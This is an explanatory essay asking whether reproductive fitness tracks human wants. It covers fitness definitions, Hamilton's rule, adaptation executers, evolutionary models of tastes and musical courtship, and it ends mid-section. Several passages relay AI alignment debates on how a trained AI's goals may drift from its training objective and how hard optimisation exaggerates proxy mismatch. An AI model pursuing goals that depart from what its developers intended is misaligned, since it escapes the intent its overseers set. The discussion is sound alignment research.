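# Is reproductive fitness a good proxy for what humans want?

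## The argument and the terms it uses

In evolutionary biology, an individual's fitness is the expected contribution of its heritable traits to later generations. Traits that raise fitness tend to spread through a population. Human desires have an evolutionary history too, so it seems reasonable to expect fitness to be some guide to what people want. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, have argued for decades about how good a guide it is. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, have argued about it more recently.

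The argument for using fitness as a guide starts with the ancestors of people now living. Some felt drawn to healthy, capable and reliable companions, others did not much care, and part of that difference was heritable. Those who cared found better mates and better help, so more of their children survived, and the children inherited the attraction. After enough generations, almost everyone wants the sort of thing that used to lead to descendants. This seems to fit what people do want, which is to be musical, athletic, intelligent and trustworthy, and to have partners and friends who are. An athletic person is probably healthy, an intelligent one can probably provide, a trustworthy one will probably stay and help, and a musical one has at least shown stamina, memory and good hearing. So anyone who knows what raises fitness knows a good deal about what people want. A want here is any state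 that moves a person to choose or plan for something, with or without a reason, so the argument also covers wants nobody can explain.

Fitness is appealing as a proxy for human wants because it is a single quantity with a worked-out theory behind it and an obvious measure, the number of children a person has. Human wants, by contrast, form a long, untidy list that nobody has managed to write down. A proxy is something one measures or pursues in place of something else because the two usually go together, so fitness can serve as one if wants follow it. Using fitness to guess at wants requires only a loose correlation, but using it to replace them, so that whatever raised people's fitness would count as giving them what they want, requires a correlation that also holds in unusual cases. It is easy to argue for the first use and then assume the second without further argument.

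The list of four traits has no particular author. The nearest published basis for it is work on mate choice by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. In *Mate choice turns cognitive*, Miller and Todd (1998) take the adaptive goal of mate choice to be a partner of the highest possible "reproductive quality", which includes heritable fitness, health, fertility, status, intelligence and parenting ability. Nobody can see reproductive quality directly, so Miller and Todd model the chooser as inferring it from cues, using a scheme adapted from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In their model, some hidden traits underlie a person's value as a mate, including an efficient nervous system and a capacity for cooperative relationships. Vocabulary, wit and inventive storytelling are cues to an efficient nervous system, and the chooser perceives them as intelligence. Kindness, generosity and morality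 are cues to the capacity for cooperation, and the chooser perceives them as a good personality. In Brunswik's original version, the chooser gives more weight to cues that correlate better with the trait behind them.

The same article lists music, along with language, art and humour, among the abilities that "might" work as courtship displays. The source for athletic ability is weaker still. In *Paleo fitness and sexual fitness*, an essay for an online fitness magazine that reports no new data, Miller (2016) describes hunting, climbing and hours of dancing as ways prehistoric people could show off their health to potential mates. Both pieces are about mates, so extending their reasoning to friends, or to what people want for themselves, needs separate support.

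### What fitness is, and how to count it

Most studies of humans measure reproductive success, the number of surviving offspring an individual has. Fitness is the expected number, so luck can make the two differ. If one identical twin is killed by a rockfall at twenty and the other has six children, they have the same fitness despite their different reproductive success. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, borrows the biologist Alan Grafen's definition of fitness as the number of offspring that "a given design of animal will on average produce", which makes fitness a property of the design rather than of any one animal. The average matters because if the fittest were by definition whoever reproduced most, "the fittest reproduce most" would be an empty statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how opponents of natural selection have long complained that the theory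 is empty in this way.

Even the average number of offspring is not quite the right measure of fitness. An animal that produced dozens of sterile young would score well on it but contribute nothing to later generations. Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, hold that the standard counterexamples defeat only the formula "expected number of offspring". They keep the underlying idea of fitness as a propensity and offer new mathematics for it. In practice, researchers count surviving children, and over a large sample much of the luck averages out. The count still omits anything a person does to help relatives reproduce.

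Inclusive genetic fitness adds that in. It covers effects on relatives' reproduction as well as one's own, weighted by relatedness. The idea comes from the biologist William Hamilton, whose papers of 1964 showed how a costly act of help could spread. As *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* explains the reasoning, it makes no difference to a gene's success whether it sits in the body of the helper or of the recipient, so long as it leaves more copies than the alternative version. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which a gene for helping spreads:

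rB > C

C is the fitness the helper loses, B is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their genetic relatedness, which is one half for full siblings.

*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* gives measured values for every term in long-tailed tits, small birds among which some adults help to raise the broods of others. Helping lowers a helper's chance of surviving to the next year by 0.23. A survivor produces on average 0.26 male recruits (young that live to join the breeding population) and has a relatedness of 0.48 to them, so C is 0.23 × 0.26 × 0.48, or about 0.029. Most of the gain comes through the brood, which has 8.9 chicks, 53 per cent of them male. Help raises their recruitment rate by 0.062, which adds about 0.29 male recruits. The average relatedness of helper to brood is 0.16, so this part of rB is about 0.047. Help also makes the breeding male slightly more likely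 to survive, which adds roughly 0.001. The total rB of 0.048 is greater than C, so helping should spread.

Counting only the helper's own chicks would have made the behaviour look like a loss. Counting only a person's own children similarly leaves out the contribution of a childless aunt who kept four nephews alive.

Biologists still disagree about how much Hamilton's rule explains. In its most general form, the rule holds for every case of natural selection, including those that don't involve relatives. *The inclusive fitness controversy* acknowledges that there is room to doubt whether something so abstract explains anything about social evolution. The rule's predictions were nonetheless accurate in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, an experiment with evolving robots, even though the robots' artificial genes broke most of the assumptions biologists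 usually make when they apply the rule.

### Fitness indicators

Individuals choosing a mate cannot see fitness directly, so they rely on fitness indicators, which are traits that reveal health or genetic quality because they are burdensome or hard to fake. The standard example is the peacock's tail, which a starving or parasite-ridden bird cannot grow or maintain. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that such signals are informative because they are burdensome. If a signal were easy to produce, low-quality animals could produce it too. Miller's human example is telling a story on a first date, which requires verbal fluency and a well-functioning mind.

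An indicator of genetic quality is worth attending to only if individuals differ in genetic quality, and evolutionary psychologists disagree about whether they do. Selection tends to use up genetic variation because a gene that improves the design eventually spreads to everyone. Symons therefore expects consistent selection for a trait to reduce its heritability (the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences) to zero in most cases, so choosing a mate for that trait would bring no genetic benefit. But Miller and Todd point out that every human psychological trait studied has a heritability above zero, and that most fall between 0.3 and 0.8. They argue that new mutations, migration and changing conditions keep replenishing genetic variation.

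Their figures show that some variation remains, but they don't show that it has much to do with fitness, since a trait can be highly heritable and make no difference to how many descendants a person leaves. Finding out how much the variation affects fitness requires counting descendants for each trait.

### Adaptation executers

The argument rests on a premise about a trait's ancestral environment, the range of past conditions under which selection shaped the trait. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) define this environment as a "statistical composite" of the conditions that ancestors met, weighted by how often they met them and how much those conditions affected fitness. They reject the common picture of it as a particular place, usually an African savannah. Each adaptation has its own composite, so the one for the human eye differs from the one for language, which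 began to evolve far later.

They use incest avoidance to show what happens when conditions leave that range. People seem to identify their siblings partly by whom they lived with in the first few years of life, and this closeness reduces later sexual interest. The cue was reliable for most of human history because small children who grew up together were usually kin. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children who grew up together in small groups later showed a lack of sexual interest in one another, although they would have been suitable partners. This is a mismatch, meaning a change of conditions after which a drive no longer has the effect on fitness that explains why it exists. The mechanism works as it did before, and Tooby and Cosmides consider it irrelevant whether the avoidance now helps or harms anyone's fitness.

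A creature built this way is an adaptation executer. It acts on drives that raised its ancestors' fitness, without aiming at fitness. The phrase comes from a 1992 chapter in which the same two authors wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, that alignment researchers still draw on. His example is taste buds, which have not changed since sugar and fat were scarce and critical, even though ice cream is now everywhere. He remarks that nobody whose deliberate goal was to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving.

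Symons, following Cosmides and Tooby, holds that no mind could simply want fitness. A mind whose only rule was to maximise offspring would be like a chess program whose only rule was "win", which states the goal but doesn't help choose a move. Yudkowsky, in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), thinks such a mind is possible. If it wanted only inclusive fitness and knew that fatty food helps a child survive the winter, it would eat fatty food without needing to like it. He argues that humans don't have such minds because natural selection cannot rebuild a brain from scratch. Long before any animal could reason that far ahead, brains were driven by immediate rewards that correlated with reproduction, such as the taste of an apple. When humans evolved the ability to reason, they used it to get more of those rewards. On either account, people pursue food, sex, status and company, and whether this increases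 their fitness depends on circumstances.

Alignment researchers care about this question because they work with a comparable process. Training a neural network means adjusting it repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise its score on some measure. That measure is the selection criterion, which in evolution is reproduction. Evolution is these researchers' standard example of a process that selected for one thing and produced minds that want others, and they usually cite contraception as evidence. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (2022) observes that people regularly trade fitness off against other things, and warns that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* objects that the drive for status has held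 up well under modern conditions, and Quintin Pope, in a comment on Soares's post, argues that evolution differs too much from the training of AI systems for the comparison to be informative. If fitness were a good proxy for human wants, the example would be much weaker, and anyone trying to specify human values for a machine would have a shortcut.

### Enjoying a trait, choosing it and having it

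The claim that people "want" musical ability conflates enjoying the trait, as when listening to a recording of Bach, with wanting it in a partner or ally and wanting to have it oneself. Many people love Bach but have never cared whether their spouse can play an instrument, and a person can insist on trustworthy friends while being lax about keeping their own promises.

Miller thinks men who train hard often build more muscle than most women find attractive, and he attributes this to an old drive to look formidable to other men. If he is right, the wish to be muscular and the preference for muscular partners have partly separate origins, so a survey of women's preferences is poor evidence of why men lift weights.

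Each attitude needs a separate explanation of how it leads to more descendants. Choosing a partner with a good trait can improve the children's genes or their care, while choosing an ally with the same trait brings only help. Having the trait raises fitness if it is useful in itself, or if other people choose partners and allies for it. Enjoyment is the hardest to explain, because listening to music doesn't give anyone more children unless it leads to something else. Enjoyment might also have no connection to fitness. Tooby and Cosmides sort the products of evolution into adaptations, by-products of adaptations and random effects, and a by-product could be universal and intensely felt without having raised anyone's fitness.

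### Four questions for each trait

Whether people want something may depend on whether wanting means enjoying it, choosing it or having it. Miller and Todd report that in questionnaires across many cultures both sexes rate intelligence and kindness very highly in a mate. They also note a weakness in this research, that participants typically respond to verbal descriptions of traits. Ticking "intelligent" on a form is different from falling for an intelligent person, so what people choose should count for more than what they endorse.

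One test is whether the trait raised reproductive success in small-scale or pre-industrial societies. These are the closest to the ancestral environment in which anyone can count children, though each is only one sample from the very large composite of conditions that made up that environment. Symons lists reasons to distrust such counts as evidence that a trait is an adaptation. Fever may well be an adaptation against infection, yet the people with the highest fevers might have the fewest children because they were the sickest. A third factor may affect both the trait and the number of children. People who died are missing from the sample. An effect too small to detect in one generation can matter enormously over thousands. Most of these problems matter less when the question is only whether a want and fitness go together, because a count of children is direct evidence of that, even if it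 is confounded.

Symons's objections do block the inference from fitness to wants, which the argument needs. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon found that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than men of the same age who had not. Symons observes that almost any psychology could lie behind this correlation, and that it gives no particular reason to suppose men have adaptations for killing. Anyone who inferred human wants from fitness would have to explain why their list of wants included music and honesty but not killing.

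Whether a trait raises reproductive success now is irrelevant to explaining where a want came from, as Tooby and Cosmides insist. But it is decisive for using fitness as a proxy, because anyone who tried to give people what they want by raising their fitness would be raising it under today's conditions. In the proxy's favor, Symons reports Tooby's remark that people cannot have been behaving too maladaptively since the invention of agriculture, given how many more of them there are. That is a fair point about people's behavior overall, but a particular want can lose its link to fitness while the total population grows.

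Conflicts between what people want and what serves their reproductive fitness are the most informative cases, because when the two agree, nobody can tell which one people are following. Symons describes such a conflict among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, where tobacco and cannabis were recent arrivals. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, with obvious damage to their health. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers passed up chances to earn food and goods. Men who smoked tended to be poorer, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. The smokers followed what they wanted over what served their fitness, but a drug is about the easiest example one could pick, because it acts directly on the brain's reward system. A liking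 for clever or honest company may have kept its old connection with fitness much better.

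## Which of the two is the proxy

The correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, has the same value whichever quantity comes first. But a proxy relationship has a direction, because we use one quantity to learn about the other. Sailors, for example, read a barometer to learn about the weather. So a finding that athletic people have more children wouldn't settle whether fitness is a proxy for what people want or what people want is a proxy for fitness.

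The answer depends on whether the proxy is used for selection, inference or pursuit. Suppose a university expels every student who fails mathematics. After a few years, this selection leaves mostly students who like the subject, because those who disliked it tended to fail. An employer can then infer from a graduate's degree that she probably likes mathematics. Neither fact shows that avoiding expulsion was a goal she pursued, since she may have studied because she found the problems interesting.

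Fitness and wants can stand in the same three relations. In selection, wants spread because they led to fitness, so the want is the proxy. An animal that liked ripe fruit did roughly what an animal calculating its number of descendants would have done. In inference, an observer uses what raised fitness to guess what people want, so fitness is the proxy. In pursuit, a person seeks one thing for the sake of another, as most people seek money for what it buys. Someone who sought honest friends in order to have more descendants would be using friendship as a means to fitness. If people had children only for company in old age, fitness would be a by-product.

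Fitness could be a good guide for inferring what humans want. But it would be wrong to also treat fitness as the proxy in selection, or to conclude that fitness is what people really want.

### How far a correlation reaches

How accurately we can infer what people have of something they want from their fitness depends on the correlation, r, between the two. If both variables are normally distributed and linearly related, the top 1 per cent on either one are more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, and their average is 2.67 standard deviations above it. On the other variable, the same people average r times 2.67 standard deviations above the mean.

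| Correlation r | Average on the other variable, in standard deviations above its mean | Share who are below the mean on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.5 | about 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | about 7% |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | under 0.1% |

The table is the same if the variables are swapped. At r = 0.19, the fittest 1 per cent are only slightly more gifted than average, just as the most gifted 1 per cent are only slightly fitter.

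A correlation of 0.19 lets an observer guess better than chance, but it is far too weak to justify using fitness as a substitute for what people want. Among the fittest 1 per cent, three in ten would have less of what people want than the average person.

These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the same straight-line relationship continues at extreme values. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone pushes it hard. One reason is that the relationship may curve. Suppose, for illustration, that w units of some wanted thing add w − 0.1w² to fitness, and that everyone alive has between 0 and 2 units, spread evenly. Within that range the correlation between the thing and fitness is 0.998, so a researcher might understandably call the two interchangeable. But the benefit peaks at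 5 units, falls to zero at 10 and is negative beyond that. Researchers could not reliably detect this from people with 0 to 2 units, however much data they collected.

A correlation can also break when we raise one variable without changing the cause it shares with the other. If good health makes people both better singers and more fertile, surveys will find that singing ability and fertility are correlated. But singing lessons would improve people's singing without making them more fertile.

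How much this matters depends on how hard anyone optimises. *But, do you really fundamentally care that your kids have genomes?* includes an exchange that applies the worry to AI. One side argues that the best available options often lie at extremes, where concepts that usually agree tend to differ, so an AI that optimises hard will exaggerate any mismatch between its ends and human values. The other side objects that this may prove too much, and asks whether a person and their copy would count as misaligned if each valued coffee at $40 a month and was content to value it exactly that much. The objection seems right about wants that people can satisfy, since someone who wants a moderate amount of coffee has no reason to go near the extremes. It is less reassuring about a rule such as "raise fitness as far as possible", which has no stopping point.

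### Changing one and watching the other

No correlation, however strong, can replace two tests in which somebody changes one of the variables.

One test is to change how much something contributes to fitness and see whether people's desire for it changes. If people wanted something for the sake of having descendants, they should stop wanting it when they learn that it no longer leads to any. The imaginary creatures in *Thou Art Godshatter*, who care only about inclusive fitness, would give up sweets as soon as sweets became bad for survival or reproduction. Humans often keep wanting something even when they know it won't lead to descendants, as when someone stays in love with a partner they know is infertile.

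If the want holds steady for a year after the change, the person wasn't pursuing fitness. Over hundreds of generations, the want might still fade because people who lacked it had more children. That would show that selection had acted on the want, but not what any one person was aiming at.

The other test is to change how much people have of what they want and see whether their fitness changes. A researcher could offer free music lessons to a random half of a town and count the children and grandchildren of both halves. If the lessons made no difference, any correlation between musical skill and family size in that town came from something else. If the half offered lessons had more descendants, satisfying the want still increases fitness there, even if none of the musicians care about fitness.

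The two tests can give different results. An adaptation executer keeps a want even if satisfying it no longer raises fitness. Fitness can also rise without bringing any want closer to being satisfied, which complicates using fitness as a proxy for wants. For example, gamete donation can greatly increase a person's number of descendants, but most people have no interest in it.

### Why selection favours tastes

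Why would selection produce creatures that want food, sex and company at all? Selection favors creatures that leave more descendants, so one that wanted only descendants would seem to have the advantage.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, answer this question with a model in which a creature makes a single decision, whether to accept or reject an option such as a meal. It survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Sometimes p is higher, because the creature needs the food, and sometimes q is higher, because a jealous rival is guarding it. The creature can't observe p or q, but it has a noisy signal of each. It uses the same rule of thumb to turn both signals into estimates, although one signal may be far more reliable than the other.

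Call the true difference Δ = p − q, and the creature's estimate of that difference δ. The creature gets a utility of 1 from success and a utility of y just from accepting, which is the pleasure of eating. It therefore accepts whenever y + δ is greater than 0. Creatures with different values of y compete, and the value that wins satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The left side is the average true benefit of eating when the creature is undecided. If that average were positive, undecided creatures would generally do better to eat, so those that enjoyed food slightly more would leave more descendants, and y would rise until the average fell to zero.

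Having no taste for food at all (y = 0) is best only if the creature's estimates are right at the point where it thinks the two options are equal. A creature that perfectly understood the causes and statistics of its world would meet that condition, and would do best by wanting only descendants. Almost any other creature would do better with some built-in liking or dislike. Symons and Yudkowsky disagree over whether a mind could simply want fitness. In this model such a mind is possible, but it does best only if it misjudges nothing that matters to its decisions.

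The benefit is easy to calculate in one of the worked cases in Samuelson and Swinkels. The creature sees p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The true value of q is always one third, but the creature's impression of it is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. A creature with no taste for the option succeeds half the time. The best taste, y = 1/3, raises this to about 52.5 per cent, and a creature that knew q would reach 55.6 per cent. So a crude liking closes a little under half of the gap between these creatures' success rates without giving the creature any new information about q.

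Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shapes the creature's likings instead of improving its knowledge because a liking is much easier to adjust. If some animals like carrots a bit more than others, and the ones that like them do better, the liking spreads, however complicated the chemistry. A brain with innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on pregnancy would take vastly more trial and error to evolve. Individuals can't easily learn such things for themselves either, since nobody lives long enough to discover, for example, that famine can follow many generations of plenty.

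In the model, an option that contributes more to fitness isn't necessarily wanted more, which makes it hard to infer wants from fitness. The taste, y, makes up for the creature's mistakes about an option's value, so where the creature makes no mistakes it needs no taste, however valuable the option. Samuelson and Swinkels give courtship as an example: an animal that likes sex and knows what leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. The mistake that matters is the one the creature makes when it is undecided about accepting the option, and this can differ from its average mistake. In one of their cases, the creature overrates the option on average, but selection still favours a taste that pushes it further towards accepting.

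The taste also grows stronger as the creature's information gets worse. If the average true benefit is a + bt when the creature estimates it at t, then the best taste is a/b. A smaller b means that the estimate carries less information about the truth, and it makes the best taste larger. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't stop themselves blinking for more than a few seconds, or suppress a cough at a dinner party when water goes down the wrong way. People rarely have good evidence that not coughing would be wise. Ranking human wants by strength would therefore give quite a different order from ranking their objects by value to fitness, even in the ancestral environment.

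How much people want something can even depend on whether it is in front of them. Cashews on the coffee table are harder to resist than cashews in the pantry, and many people would be happiest if nobody had put them out. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this pattern is useful when a creature's information is more reliable in one setting than in another. A hunter who thinks a trip too dangerous is probably right, since he can learn a lot about current hazards. His judgement that he doesn't need a steak within reach is less reliable, because he can't know when the next famine will come. If leaving a visible steak uneaten feels bad, he will eat it and still think carefully before hunting. He wants the steak more when he can see it, even though its nutritional value is the same.

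They describe the built-in utilities as "a better or worse proxy for what really counts", which in their model is reproduction.

### Learning from one's own children

The economist Arthur Robson reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), he asks why a creature couldn't watch how many offspring each choice produced and repeat whatever worked. He answers that no creature has enough offspring to learn from, so one that judged foods this way would often draw the wrong lesson. An inherited liking for the right food draws on the experience of a very large number of ancestors.

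Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, reduce this to a choice between two options. Option A gives one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3. Option B reverses those probabilities. One creature tries each option once, commits to whichever did better, and tosses a coin if they tie. It commits to A only two times in three. A second creature, born preferring A, always chooses it. The second creature averages 1.67 offspring and the first averages 1.56. This modest difference compounds, so from an equal start the lineage with the preference would be about twice as large after ten generations.

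This explains why creatures have tastes, but not why they also think. Robson's explanation is that conditions change too fast for selection to have produced automatons that do the right thing in every situation. He borrows a metaphor from economics, in which the owner of a firm hires a manager who knows more about daily operations and gives him an incentive to use that knowledge well. Nature is the owner, the individual is the manager, and utility is the incentive. For example, selection over many generations produced a liking for a varied diet, but the individual has to work out where to find the food this week.

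Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) makes the point about new conditions precise. It uses a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between gambles, such as slot machines, without knowing how well each pays. A creature whose utility reflects its expected rate of producing offspring can adapt quickly to any such gambles with a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that does as well with all possible gambles must lead to choices that fit this utility.

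Robson also compares utility with how the chess computer Deep Blue evaluated positions. Deep Blue couldn't calculate to the end of the game, so it searched some moves ahead and added up scores for the pieces and the position. Symons's chess program, with its single rule "win", lacked such scores. A knight has a score because knights have tended to help win games, and the program still counts that score in the occasional position where losing the knight would win.

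In the models so far, the creature's tastes make up for what it doesn't know. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask whether tastes could make up for it completely. They distinguish facts that have been stable over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food, from local facts that only the individual can observe, such as the strength of the prey. Assuming, among other things, that better conditions make every action more productive, they prove that a utility function exists under which an individual who knows only the local facts makes the same choices as one who knows everything. This function includes offspring plus a separate term for each intermediate good, so an individual with it would give up some expected offspring to get more food. A creature can therefore want children for their own sake and also have other wants that compete with that one,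 without any failure of selection.

These are models, and none of them measures a human want or a human's reproductive success. They show that selection would favour such wants under certain assumptions, some of them disputable. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios leave out several distinctions from other evolutionary work, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Talk of what nature "knows" or "chooses" is a metaphor, and Rayo and Robson are explicit that it stands for a long process of trial and error.

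A taste for one option can lead to more offspring than reasoning about each choice, but to far fewer if the environment changes. Suppose option A is worth 0.3 offspring and option B is worth 0.1. A creature that reasons about each choice and finds the better option 60 per cent of the time averages 0.22 offspring. A creature with a taste for A that picks it 95 per cent of the time averages 0.29. Now suppose the environment changes so that A is worth nothing and B is the better option. The reasoner still finds the better option 60 per cent of the time and averages 0.06. The creature with the taste still picks A 95 per cent of the time and averages 0.005, a twelfth as much.

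Whether the taste is worth having depends on how often such changes happen and whom they affect. If they affect individuals separately, the taste gives the higher average as long as A is worthless in fewer than 56 per cent of choices. If they affect a whole generation at once, the losses multiply from one generation to the next, and the limit falls to about one generation in ten. Robson and Robalino explain that, in general, selection tends to act more strongly against a risk that everyone shares than against the same risk when it falls on individuals independently. Tastes should therefore be safest where conditions have been stable for a very long time, and they are most vulnerable to a change that affects everybody.

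### Whether selection has a target at all

Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that evolution selects for particular traits, which keep changing, and that fitness is a number biologists calculate afterwards to express how strongly selection favoured each one. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat fitness as the target of selection and wants as a means to it, as this report has done so far. His post is a reply to alignment researchers' standard argument from evolution, that humans ended up wanting things other than fitness and a trained AI may stray from its intended goal in the same way.

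He makes the case with a moth breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder has 100 moths and, for simplicity, a single gene with a light and a dark version sets their colour. 36 moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder breeds from all of the first group, three quarters of the mixed group and half of the dark group. If each chosen moth passes on a hundred copies of the gene, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was optimising for paleness, and the two fitness values measure how much he favoured it. It would be strange to say he was optimising for fitness. The equations are the same if birds do the selecting.

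The trait that selection favours can change, as it did in wild peppered moths. Most in England were pale until factory soot blackened some cities, where dark moths were then better camouflaged. When the air cleared, pale ones took over again. Sotala adds that selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that evolves a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water and nutrients, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other, use energy to grow wood and bear less fruit than the bushes did.

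Philosophers of biology have long debated a version of this question. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that under each one, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, which is why the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler describes two coexisting families of definitions, one that makes selection depend on differences in fitness and another that makes it depend on a causal relation involving a trait.

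If Sotala is right, fitness is less useful as a guide to wants than it looked. Nobody could work out from the figures 45 and 32.5 that the breeder liked pale moths, because if the same gene affected wing size, a breeder who liked large wings might have produced the same figures. To infer a want from fitness, an observer has to know which trait did well and in what conditions, and those facts provide most of the information.

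Sotala also denies that modern humans have abandoned what selection favoured in them. He thinks people still act on separate desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, as well as others such as making art, with weights that vary by circumstance. He argues that contraception is weak evidence of a break because sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children. Infants die without care, and some foraging peoples have long limited their families by infanticide. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, fieldworkers recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births. He concludes that an AI whose training always rewarded the same thing might hold on to its goal better than humans held on to theirs.

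The longest reply under the post accepts most of the biology but rejects the conclusion. The commenter says that shifting targets are normal in machine learning too. AlphaGo, the Go program that learned to beat the best human players, might have picked up a tactic early in training because it worked against weak opponents, then dropped it once they learned to defend against it. Sotala answers that training always rewarded AlphaGo for winning. He compares evolution to a training process that rewarded the program for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. Some bacteria, for example, evolve a toxin and an antidote, lose both once all their rivals are immune, and then benefit from evolving them again.

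The commenter's better objection concerns the moth breeder, who could pick a colour at random and make sure that moths of that colour had the most offspring. In the wild, the environment varies at random instead, and the favoured colour depends on what helps moths survive and reproduce there. That criterion stays the same when the colour changes, so it seems reasonable to say that selection favours survival and reproduction. Another commenter argues similarly that animals that move between cold and warm places have had one consistent target all along, "long fur if cold, short fur if warm", and that fitness amounts to an enormous list of such conditions.

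This objection largely succeeds against the claim that selection has no constant criterion. But it doesn't make fitness a good guide to what humans want, because an observer would still need the enormous list. Another commenter objected to the argument about infanticide, saying that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already been through the heavy physical strain of pregnancy. That seems correct, and if so, cheap contraception changed more than Sotala allows, even if the wish to limit family size is old.

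A later discussion, *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, adds that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which by some counts make up far more of life than humans do. One participant summarises the natural response as "so what?" That response is fair here too, because the number of bacteria has no bearing on what selection did to human wants.

In his answer to the longest reply, Sotala separates a weak and a strong form of the evolution argument, which he thinks people conflate. The weak form is that a drive, once it exists, keeps working the same way even if changed conditions give it consequences unlike those that made it spread. An AI trained to pursue a goal in one setting may therefore fail to pursue it in another. He accepts this. The strong form is that humans now do things completely unrelated to what evolution selected for, so we should expect a trained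 AI's behaviour to depart from its intended goal until it is practically unrecognisable. He rejects this because he thinks people still want recognisably the same things as their ancestors. The commenter replies that the weak form is already enough to worry about, and the two then argue about abstract goals such as knowledge and justice, which can lead to entirely new behaviour.

Both accept that a want can stay the same while its effect on fitness changes. They disagree about how far the resulting behaviour strays from what would increase fitness. There is no reason to expect the same answer for every want, since a taste for company may still bring help with children while a taste for sugar may now reduce fitness.

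## Musical and athletic ability

People can live without music or sport, yet they practise both for years and pay to watch those who are good at them. Both look like promising cases for the view that wants track fitness, since a good singer may have a healthy brain and a strong man may bring home more meat. But the main data on how many children musical people have come from modern Sweden, where contraception is easy to get, so it is hard to say whether musical skill used to lead to more children. For strong men, nearly all the data come from societies without easy access to contraception, which makes it hard to say whether strength still leads to more children today.

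### Music as courtship

Charles Darwin found music puzzling because he thought neither enjoying nor producing musical notes was "of the least use to man" in daily life (quoted in Savage, Loui and colleagues, 2020, *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*). He proposed that music first evolved "for the sake of charming the opposite sex", as birdsong did. According to the review *Love songs and serenades*, the traits that listeners chose could be completely arbitrary in his original theory. A good singer would then have left more descendants simply because others liked singing and his sons inherited his voice. The review adds that Darwin was reportedly very attracted to his wife's musical ability, which may have influenced his thinking.

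Miller and most later supporters treat music as a fitness indicator instead. In *Origins of music in credible signaling*, Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning before rejecting it. Playing well requires time to practise and a brain and body mostly undamaged by mutation, infection and faulty development. Listeners can't observe these things directly, but they can hear how well someone plays. Those who preferred good players would have got better mates, and their preference would have favoured still more impressive playing.

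If music evolved to attract mates, men should be better at making it and women better at judging it, because women have to invest more in each child. Musical behaviour should also change at puberty, as other mating traits do, and people should make music mainly when courting. Mehr and colleagues find little sign of any of this. Small children and adults enjoy each other's music. People everywhere use music for work, healing, greeting visitors and mourning. Tone-deafness is as common in women as in men, and so is musical anhedonia, a specific inability to enjoy music.

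*Sex Differences in Human Music Perception are Negligible* (2023), the largest comparison of the sexes, reports tests of 360,009 men and 194,291 women from 208 countries. The differences ranged from 0.009 to 0.111 standard deviations. Even at 0.111, a random member of the better-scoring sex would outscore a random member of the other only about 53 times in 100. These small differences are more persuasive evidence that the sexes are similar than the paper's formal test for a difference in general musical ability, which gave a Bayes factor of 0.6. On the usual reading, this means that the results were about 1.7 times as likely if the sexes are equal as if they differ.

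These results are evidence against the idea that men performed and women judged, but weaker evidence against a version in which both sexes did both. Miller and Todd report that both men and women rate intelligence very highly in a mate. If both also valued musical skill, there would be little reason to expect either sex to be better at music.

### The Swedish twins

The most direct prediction is that musical people should have more sexual partners and more children. *Did sexual selection shape human music?* (Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, 2015) tested this on more than 10,000 Swedish twins. According to Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All*, the twins were born between 1959 and 1985 and answered questions about their sexual history in 2005 or 2006. In 2012–13 they reported how many children they had and took tests of intelligence and musical aptitude. The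 aptitude tests measured how well they could tell apart pitches, melodies and rhythms. The twins also rated their musical achievement on a seven-point scale, from no involvement in music, through amateur musician at four, to professional with major recognition.

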